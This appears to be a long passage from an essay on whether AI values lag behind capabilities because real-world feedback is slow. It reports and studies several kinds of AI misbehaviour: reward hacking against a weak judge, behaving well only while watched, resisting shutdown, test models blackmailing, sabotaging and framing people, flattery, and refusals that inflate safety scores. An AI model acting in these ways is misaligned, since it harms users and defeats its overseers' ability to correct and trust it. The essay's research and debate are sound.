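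Playing safe is also hard, because refusing can have uncertain effects too. If the evening chatbot treated every uncertain outcome as bad, it would refuse to talk to the lonely man, but nobody knows how five years of refusals would affect him either.

Millidge himself also warned that a model trained hard against a weaker judge may find the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful reply in 1,000. A model that tries a million harmful replies during training will find about 1,000 that earn approval, and training will make those replies more likely.

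### Why values might come later

Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that an AI's abilities will extend to new situations much further than its good behaviour will.

Nate Soares starts from the fact that good methods work everywhere. Arithmetic is the same in a shop and in a rocket laboratory, so very different kinds of training all push a system towards the same correct way of doing it. He compares this to a well that systems slide into. But the same methods serve any goal, and he sees no similar force that pulls a system's goals towards what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the difference by saying that contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals.

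For example, if the evening chatbot gives the man the wrong time for the last bus, he misses it and complains. But if training has left the chatbot with the aim of keeping him talking, it can pursue that aim for years without making a false prediction.

Soares expects that some system will eventually become able to work far outside the situations it trained in, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects its good behaviour to fail at that point, partly because that behaviour conflicts with the system's other goals. For example, a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown works against that goal. His main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Their appetites served that end well enough until people became clever enough to invent condoms.

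One reply is that developers, unlike evolution, can foresee the problem, look for it and change the training. Soares agrees that this gives them a better chance, but doubts that current proposals are good enough.

Another reply is that people do punish bad conduct. A rude assistant loses customers, and a company whose chatbot harms children gets sued. This provides some correction, although it can take years. But sanctions only discourage what people notice and punish, so a system could learn to behave well only while someone is watching. Faster feedback wouldn't solve that problem. Soares argues that nothing ties a system's goals to people's interests, however quickly complaints arrive.

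His view is hard to test in advance. He wrote that a model's ability to answer moral questions is "not much evidence either way", and that he expects little new evidence before the dangerous moment, which he admits is inconvenient.

### Two meanings of learning

Millidge and Soares could both be right, because a system can judge well what people want without trying to bring it about. A good con artist, for example, understands his victim's hopes better than most of the victim's friends do, but uses that understanding to cheat him.

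Pessimists and optimists also have different systems in mind, as Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, pointed out in a 2025 review of the debate. The pessimists are mostly concerned with what he calls autonomous learning, in which a system works out new ideas for itself, keeps the coherent ones and builds on them, as humanity has done over many generations. Optimists tend to reason from language models, which get much of their knowledge from what people have already worked out.

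The difference matters because new ideas create new choices. A model that mostly repeats what people know will mostly face choices people have already written about, so Millidge's first step applies. A system that invents a new technology will face choices nobody has discussed. It might still judge them well, but plentiful writing about older choices isn't a strong reason to expect that.

The two sides do disagree about something that can be tested now, which is whether good conduct carries over to situations unlike the training.

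### Questions that no outcome will answer

There is another reason to expect values to lag, which would apply even if an AI system sincerely tried to do what is right. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), the software engineer Wei Dai argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He lists five ways this could happen:

- people answer the questions first and build the answers into AI;
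- people come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that in;
- AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from people;
- everyone stops developing technology for a long period of reflection, perhaps thousands or millions of years;
- AI systems remain open to correction and keep their users safe while the users work on the questions.

Dai thinks competition and poor coordination make all five difficult. He also thinks technology is likely to move faster, because engineers can test ideas by experiment or simulation, while philosophy has no comparable test. Developers can therefore push AI hard in engineering without going far wrong.

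The evening chatbot raises a question of this kind. Suppose a five-year trial measures everything it was designed to measure, and the results show that the man is perfectly content and no longer has any human friends. We still wouldn't know whether he has lost something important, and waiting another five years wouldn't help us find out.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed with Dai in the discussion of the post. He expected advanced AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people, and noted that the internet has plenty of philosophy to learn from. If developers first built an AI system that accepts correction, he argued, it could then help with the hard questions. Dai replied that people wouldn't know whether such a system was helping or misleading them unless they already understood how good philosophical reasoning works. He conceded that people somehow developed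 philosophical ability without understanding it, so AI systems might too.

Shah's suggestion seems reasonable for questions that can stay open for a while. It works less well if powerful systems force an early answer, for instance because millions of people are already living as the lonely man does.

### Wisdom as stored experience

Some of what people call wisdom comes from slow real-world feedback that has already arrived. Rudolf Laine developed this idea in essays that won the top prize in a 2024 competition, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*.

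Laine borrows Millidge's distinction between *direct* and *amortised optimisation*. Direct optimisation means solving a problem by comparing options on the spot, as a chess player does when working through possible moves. Amortised optimisation means reusing the results of earlier effort and experience, as a player does when relying on standard openings. Laine thinks wisdom consists largely of using such stored results well.

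In one of his examples, people in South America use a long, tedious method to prepare manioc, a root that contains poison. A clever newcomer might test a quicker method, notice no ill effects and persuade his friends to adopt it. Twenty years later they would fall ill, and nobody would connect the illness with the cooking. If asked, the traditional cooks could only have said that they had always done it this way. Their tradition preserved the result of a very long process of trial and error that no individual remembered.

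Laine asked whether the language models of the time were at a peak of wisdom relative to intelligence. The rumoured figures he used give this some support, since they imply that training GPT-4 took as much computation as writing 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly all the computation had therefore gone into storing experience before anyone asked the model a question. But he found the models' wisdom shallower than people's, and thought they were poor at working out what to believe. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which shifts the balance towards intelligence, so any such peak has probably passed.

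### When the lessons go out of date

Stored experience is most useful in a world that changes slowly. Laine illustrates this with a simple model. Let *I* be the amount of fresh thinking that people and machines do each year, growing at a rate *g*, and suppose that old lessons lose their relevance at a rate *k*. If both rates stay constant, adding up all the past thinking that still applies gives a stock of

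*A* = *I* / (*g* + *k*).

With growth of 3% a year and a loss of 2%, the stock of experience is worth 20 years of current thinking. If growth rises to 30% and the loss to 20%, it eventually falls to two years' worth. Experience never becomes worthless in this model, but people have to work out much more for themselves.

The longer a lesson takes to learn, the more relevance it loses before it can be used. If its relevance decays continuously at 2% a year, a lesson that takes five years to learn keeps about 90% of its relevance. At 20% a year, it keeps only 37%. A finding about how chatbots affected friendships in 2026 might be of limited use in 2031, when a user's friends have chatbots too.

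In *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), which he describes as speculative, Millidge is more optimistic about stored answers. He compares everything a civilisation has worked out to a sphere, with new problems only at the surface. If the sphere's radius doubles, the ratio of its surface to its volume halves, so a growing share of questions already have answers. However, old answers become harder to find and use as language and technology change, so someone has to keep refreshing them.

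The comparison works better for chemistry than for norms, because a new kind of relationship can change what people expect of the old kinds, while most earlier discoveries in chemistry stay true after a new one. Language models have also been poor at estimating how everyday norms changed over twenty years, which suggests that they don't update their answers about norms well by themselves.

Wisdom may also include skills that help people in situations where they have no experience. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues stress metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. It includes intellectual humility, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to context. Someone with no experience of chatbots could still recognise that and proceed carefully. A model could learn to do the same without waiting years for real-world feedback,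 although recognising its inexperience wouldn't by itself tell it what to do.

### Does useful ability have to wait too?

These arguments about order all assume that capability and values can develop at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) suggests that the difference in speed may be smaller than it looks, because useful capabilities also have to be learned in the real world.

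They argue that much of the knowledge needed for a job is unwritten, and that many failures appear only in use. A developer has to release a system in a limited way, see where it fails, fix it and then expand its use. This is slow because mistakes can be expensive or dangerous. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, have spent many years expanding from a few streets to whole cities.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a care home robot would learn to do its work and to treat residents properly over the same months, and couldn't master the work in a laboratory first. AI would also change the world more slowly than the pessimists fear, because each new use would take time to spread.

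AI progress in 2026 supports this argument for only some kinds of work. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answers. AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics without first needing to be deployed in an office or a hospital.

This pattern also complicates Millidge's case. He expected judgment to come before ability partly because proofs are easier to check than to find. In mathematics, however, easy checking allowed ability to catch up quickly. Developers can use any easy, reliable method of judging results to train a model to produce better ones. If people could judge the long-term effects of a conversation as easily as they can check a proof, developers could have trained chatbots to produce good effects just as fast.

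Feedback also arrives at different speeds within the same deployment. A company can find out in minutes whether its chatbot persuaded someone and within weeks whether he renewed his subscription, but it takes years to find out whether he is better off. A deployed system may therefore learn to influence people faster than it learns what is good for them.

### Teaching a model to act on what it knows

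Developers can get quick feedback on values by writing down what good conduct looks like and having a language model grade answers against that description. This method only covers what people already know, but it can still improve how a model acts. Two studies from 2026 examined how far such improvements carry over to new situations.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They put it in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Then they compared different kinds of extra training.

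| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

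Thousands of examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. Conversations in which the AI advised a user on the user's own ethical problem were the most efficient of all, even though they were the least like the tests.

Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote this advice. It drafted the dilemmas and answers, then revised the answers using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (its account of how Claude should behave). When the researchers skipped the final revision, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. So a model that misbehaved in about a fifth of the tests could, with some guidance, write the advice that nearly eliminated its misbehaviour. It needed no new information from the outside world about whether blackmail is wrong.

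Kutasov and colleagues think the model misbehaved mainly because of a gap in its earlier training. Nearly all of Anthropic's training on values used ordinary conversations, but the tests required the model to act on its own with software tools. In these unfamiliar situations, it seems to have relied on what it had learned from general text, including fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

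Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in a test can make the model look safer than it is. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

Different models can also learn different values from the same examples of good behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read documents about different sets of intended values, then gave both identical training on how to behave. The models could still end up with different values. Similarly, a chatbot that sees examples of ending a conversation at midnight might learn to protect people's sleep or to save its owner's electricity. This is a small version of Soares's worry that good behaviour in training doesn't determine a system's aims.

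### From health advice to honest programming

OpenAI found more extensive carry-over in 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote criteria for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They generated difficult conversations in 12 fields, including health and law, and rewarded a model for meeting the criteria. These conversations made up 5% of its reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them.

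The model with the special training did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. The researchers then trained another model with special conversations only about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. On impossible programming tasks, which tempt a model to cheat, its honesty score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect.

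The improvement depended on what Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded, not just on having more conversations. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant gains on a selection of the tests.

On the 16 tests that used data from real users, though, the average gain was only 3.6 points. The model also refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. Refusals can't explain most of the gains, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases that both models answered.

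Refusals may matter more for the lonely man. On a test of whether a model encourages unhealthy emotional reliance, the special training raised the score from 0.825 to a perfect 1. It also raised refusals on this kind of test by 33 percentage points. A refusal is sometimes the right answer, but a chatbot could do very well on such a test by turning lonely people away. The researchers didn't follow anyone to find out whether being turned away would be good for them.

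### Mixed evidence on carry-over

Some kinds of training carry over much less well. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to behave well in dilemmas like those in their tests, it didn't misbehave any less in separate automated audits. Their impression is that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than giving only examples, and that doing both works best.

Leading models also still misbehave. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test cases in which they sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

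Good conduct seems to have some common core, though a weak one so far. If it were a single trait, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on others, but Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.107 between tests across OpenAI's models. That is more than chance would produce, but a model's rank on one test typically accounts for only about 1% of the variation in its rank on another.

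These results count somewhat against the idea that good behaviour is just a collection of patches. If it were, training on health advice shouldn't make a model more honest about programming. The results don't test Soares's main prediction, because none of the models had suddenly become able to work far beyond its training, and he expected test scores to improve before that point.

### Why more waiting doesn't cure a failure to act

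A system can learn from real-world feedback which actions turn out well. If it already has that information but acts otherwise, getting it again won't change much.

Suppose the evening chatbot detects 90% of the cases in which the man needs a push to ring his sister, but gives him that push in only half of the cases it detects. It then does the right thing 45% of the time. Years of further evidence might make its detection perfect, which would raise the figure to 50%. Training it to give the push whenever it detects the need would raise the figure to 90%, and the developer could start that training without waiting for more evidence.

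More feedback can even make things worse. If flattery earns good ratings, another million ratings will teach the chatbot to flatter more skilfully.

Some failures may still take time to discover. A chatbot might give good advice for six months and then begin to discourage the man from seeing his sister, perhaps because its training included no conversations that long. Someone would have to run or simulate a six-month relationship to notice, but they could then correct the behaviour without waiting to find out whether seeing less of a sister harms people.

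The table gives a prediction that sets each position apart from the others, and a result that would count against it.

| Position | Distinctive prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Values first (Millidge) | In unfamiliar situations, models will judge outcomes well before they can bring them about. | A model carries out new kinds of plans successfully but misjudges whether people will welcome the results. |
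| Values later (Soares) | Good conduct will survive many improvements, then fail when a system can work far beyond its training, even if it still answers moral questions correctly. | Systems make that leap and their good conduct survives without any new method to protect it. |
| Philosophical difficulty (Dai) | Technology will pull further ahead of philosophy, even if AI systems are honest and well-meaning. | AI systems help people resolve old moral questions, and people have good reasons to trust the answers. |
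| Wisdom as stored experience (Laine) | Equally intelligent models will give worse advice where circumstances change quickly and old records mislead. | Models advise people as well about new kinds of relationship as about old ones. |
| Learning through deployment (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Skill at a real job and good treatment of the people involved will improve together, at the pace of real use. | A system does a complex job well from the first day but takes years to learn how to treat people. |

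## How wide a gap would slow feedback open, and what would narrow it?

Slow feedback might leave value competence only a year or two behind capability, but AI systems could change a great deal in that time. The gap depends on how much of the work has to wait for real-world feedback and how much AI speeds up the rest.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967, when he was writing about adding processors to a computer. Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before, so they limit how fast the whole job can go. Let *w* be the share of the work that waits on the world, and *k* the speed-up of everything else. *Amdahl's law* gives the speed-up of the whole job:

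*S* = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

Suppose two efforts would each take ten years without help from AI. One gives an AI system a new capability and spends 2% of its time waiting. The other teaches the system to treat people well over long relationships and spends 20% of its time waiting. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times as fast, the second effort still waits two years, but its eight years of other work shrink to 0.8, for a total of 2.8 years. The capability effort takes about 1.2 years.

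| Speed-up of the other work (*k*) | Capability effort (2% waiting) | Value effort (20% waiting) | Gap | Value time ÷ capability time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | None | 1 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 0.9 years | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 7 |
| Unlimited | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 10 |

The gap in years soon levels off, because it can't exceed the difference between the two waits (2 − 0.2 = 1.8 years). The ratio keeps growing for much longer, and it may matter more. When *k* is 10, capability researchers work about 8.5 times as fast as before, so in the 1.6-year gap they could do work that used to take almost 14 years. With an unlimited speed-up, they could do 90 years' worth in the 1.8-year gap.

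### Nobody has measured the wait

The 2% and 20% are invented, and nobody has measured *w* for either kind of work. Others who use the formula have the same problem. For example, *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing a design takes 20% of a project, doing that part 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. The paper presents this as an illustration and notes that real work doesn't happen strictly in sequence.

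Biomedical research may offer the closest thing to a measurement of this gap. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed reports of how much AI had sped up each stage of a research project. They concluded that future systems might do mental tasks up to 100 times as fast and physical tasks up to 25 times as fast, but warned that biology, access to data and human oversight could severely limit the gains. The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that experiments would speed up that much, and all eight expected scientists' slow adoption of new tools to be a critical bottleneck.

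Some of the waiting is avoidable, though. One protein engineering project in their review took six months, including shipping delays. The people who ran it thought better planning could cut that to two months, and running continuously could cut it to one or two weeks.

Running studies at the same time also shortens the wait. If the value effort's two years of waiting consist of four consecutive six-month studies that don't depend on each other, researchers can run all four at once and wait only six months. With *k* at 10, the effort then takes 1.3 years instead of 2.8, almost as little as the capability effort. The wait is still two years if each study depends on the one before.

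When studies overlap with other work, they may also cause no delay until AI speeds up that work. Suppose a project needs two years of studies and eight years of other work, and both can start at the same time. Today the studies add nothing to the total. If AI cuts the other work to 0.8 years, researchers have to wait another 1.2 years for the studies to finish. So even a careful measurement of *w* today could miss a bottleneck that appears later.

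*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats human thinking as the part of a job that AI can't speed up, mentions a more hopeful argument, Gustafson's law. Extra workers who can't finish a fixed job sooner can still do more in the same time. AI can't shorten a five-year trial of an evening chatbot, but it could help researchers run a hundred different trials in those five years and learn much more from each.

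### Six new models before the first verdict

By the time a slow harm appears, the developer may have replaced the model that caused it. Suppose the harm takes 24 months of use to show and the developer releases a new model every four months. The developer will have released six successors by the time anyone can see what the original did. If the developer immediately changes the newest model, the first full test of that change ends in month 48, after another six releases.

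Such a study is also hard to run. Unless the developer keeps the original model in service for two years, participants will have used six different models for four months each. The result would describe all six together, so nobody could tell which model caused it.

A finding about an old model still applies to a new one if the cause of the harm is still there. Suppose the lonely man lost touch with his friends because he spent every evening at home talking to the chatbot. A new model that takes up as many evenings will probably have a similar effect, however different it is inside. But if the old model drove him away from his friends by criticising them, a successor that doesn't criticise them might be harmless.

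Researchers can prepare for this by recording what happens along the way, such as how many invitations the man turns down and what the chatbot tells him about his sister. They can then check within weeks whether a new model does the same things. A finding that the old model was harmless is harder to carry over, because it gives little information about abilities that only the new model has, such as speaking in a convincing human voice or remembering ten years of conversations.

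### What forecasters expect to stay slow

People who forecast rapid AI progress often accept that some steps will stay at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They don't expect people's thinking, learning and relationships to speed up to match. They compare the result to living through 1925–2025 while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

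Institutions also have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key US meeting about authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring the regulator to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

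MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a century of progress in a decade, partly because they argue that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy research could advance enough to make up for slower fields, even if medicine stood still. They may be right about the total, but concentrating progress in the work that depends least on slow feedback would open a gap. The results of a five-year study begun at the start of that decade would arrive after about 50 years' worth of technical change, as if someone had begun studying radio listeners in 1925 and published the results in 1975.

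Slow feedback might hold back AI capabilities as well as the learning of human norms. *AI Takeoff*, by the forum writer ronbodkin (2026), models AI systems that improve slowly at judging whether a research result has real value, because that takes real-world tests. In this model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029. If this judgment improves as fast as other research skills, the date moves to June 2027. The 20-month difference is only an illustration, because it depends on an assumed rate of learning.

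Nate Soares has argued that alignment research needs a lot of time in sequence, because leading researchers each follow their own path and adding more of them barely shortens any one path. In his deliberately crude example, if every path takes 30 years, a hundred researchers will still need 30 years. His argument is about time spent thinking, so a computer that thinks ten times as fast as a person might cover such a path in three years. But it would still have to wait five years to see how five years of the lonely man's life went.

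The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford, said in July 2026 that AI systems improving their successors probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. Writing code may not be the main limit on AI research, and progress could flatten as the problems get harder. He also thinks a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, who still needs six months to 20 years of experience to do a senior job well. Many copies could pool what they learned, but none could learn from events that hadn't happened yet.

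Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, though he can't rule out its arriving within months. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. Researchers who start now could finish two five-year trials in sequence by the end of 2036, before Ord's date, but even the results of a two-year trial would come too late for Jurkovic's.

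Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI would change the physical world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect human-level AI soon but think it will transform the world slowly. A slow transformation would leave more time for feedback, at least about effects that depend on factories and robots, but a chatbot can reach a billion people without either.

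### Getting feedback earlier

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a new system to a few users first. Suppose 1% of users get a new companion feature six months before everyone else. If it makes people withdraw from their friends within two months, the developer has four months to notice the harm and stop the wider release.

The head start helps less with a harm that takes 24 months to show. By the time the harm appears in the first group, everyone else has used the feature for 18 months. They might still escape it if the developer acts within six months, but Character.AI took 13 months to limit minors' chats after the first lawsuit over a boy's death. A staged release therefore gives useful time only if someone is already measuring the right outcome and the developer is ready to act.

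A long-term panel of users would make that more likely. Researchers would recruit thousands of people now and ask them the same questions every few months for years, including how often they see friends. In the earlier example of a man who begins avoiding his friends after six months, the developer took three years and nine months to respond. With a panel already running, analysis might take three months and changing the product another three, bringing the total to one year.

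Panels are unusually easy to adopt because they don't require anyone to slow down, but people leave them. If 15% drop out each year, a panel of 10,000 has about 4,400 members after five years, and those doing worst may be the most likely to leave. Researchers could also test what the chatbot itself causes by offering some members, chosen at random, a version that encourages them to see friends.

The panel's start date also matters. Even if a developer speeds up the analysis later, it can't go back and measure how lonely its users were before they first tried the product.

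### Acting before the feedback arrives

Late feedback is more useful when a decision can be reversed, though it comes no sooner. A developer can turn off a reminder to ring a friend much more easily than it can withdraw a companion that someone has confided in for three years. The developer could therefore introduce reminders now and wait longer before encouraging people to treat the chatbot as a partner.

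On a much larger scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a while, so that people have time to think about who should own what is there. A delay like this works best when the opportunity will still exist later.

AI systems can also defer to people on unsettled norms. If the man asks his chatbot to say that it loves him, it could explain that people disagree about whether chatbots should say this, and not decide the question itself. That gives people time to keep debating it. But asking the man only reveals what he wants, which may differ from what his family or society would accept.

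People also can't consider every case separately. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users raised an unsettled question, there would be 120,000 cases a week. Citizens' panels could agree on rules for common kinds of cases, but the chatbot would need a default behaviour in the meantime, and that default could itself become the norm.

### How much time slower development buys

In November 2026, Anthropic took two steps to slow its own development. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future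 models more capable.

The 14-day wait is a small version of a law that Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for speed limits to prevent AI models from building ever better successors without human involvement, and suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

Two groups of forecasters estimated what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported results from the AI Futures Project, which models how AI development might accelerate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used that project's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

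| Step | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
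| 60–90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |

The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by so little because other research continues. During a waiting period, researchers can likewise keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the 2–3 days are a slight underestimate. The two sets of estimates rely on the same model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

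In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. He considers that hopelessly inadequate.

Amodei proposed these waits to control self-improvement, but comparing them with harms that have already appeared gives a sense of their scale. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in about two days, so a 14-day test with real users could catch a similar problem. Sewell Setzer's alleged withdrawal took about two months, which a 60–90-day test might just cover. For new drugs with a serious safety problem, the median time to the first official safety action was 4.2 years, far longer than either test.

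Longer tests would catch more problems. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers test a new model for a minimum period before using it internally, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. She expects the period to lengthen because more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface, for example in their memory or in large groups of AI agents.

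Postponing dangerous capabilities also gives studies already under way more time to finish. The 126 days from a 60-day wait would cover about 17% of a two-year study, while the 2–3 days from the six-week delay would cover less than 0.5%. In an earlier essay that Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". That would be enough for one such study, but not for a second that builds on its results.

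Lifland wants many years of slowdown and thinks this would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but supports slowing down enough to proceed safely. He says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a company that waited alone for a two-year study would lose its lead long before the results arrived. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described the same competitive pressure and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

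Slowing both efforts equally would do little to close the gap. If *k* fell from 10 to 5 for both in the first example, the gap would shrink from 1.6 years to 1.4, but the value effort would take 3.6 years instead of 2.8. Slowing only the capability work could close the gap entirely. If its speed-up were limited to about 3.8 while the value effort's stayed at 10, both would finish in 2.8 years.

### The case against waiting

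Waiting delays the benefits of AI as well as its harms. If a new system would prevent 100,000 deaths a year from disease, releasing it two years later would mean 200,000 more deaths. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, expects enormous benefits in medicine and poverty reduction, and gives them as one reason not to stop developing AI.

AI development could also be hard to restart after a ten-year pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. This objection applies much less to a 14-day wait, or to a panel that delays nothing.

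Some evidence comes only from use, since a model that sits unused for five years produces no record of five-year relationships. For this kind of feedback, it makes more sense to release a model carefully and then keep it in use longer. If the developer in the earlier example released a new model every 12 months instead of every four, it would have released two successors, rather than six, by the time the 24-month harm appeared.

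Another drawback of keeping old models longer is that the new ones may be safer. OpenAI would not have helped users by keeping the flattering version of GPT-4o in service for a year to get a cleaner study. A developer could keep a model's social behaviour fairly stable while correcting known faults, but the corrections would make the results a little harder to interpret.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends mostly on how bad the possible harm is and whether people can recover from it. Suppose a companion feature gives each user one unit of benefit a year, but there is a 10% chance that it will seriously harm all of them after two years. Releasing it to everyone now brings each user two units of benefit in that time. Waiting for a small trial is better only if the harm to each user would outweigh 20 years of the feature's benefits. A few months of loneliness probably wouldn't be that bad,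 but losing every close friend might be.
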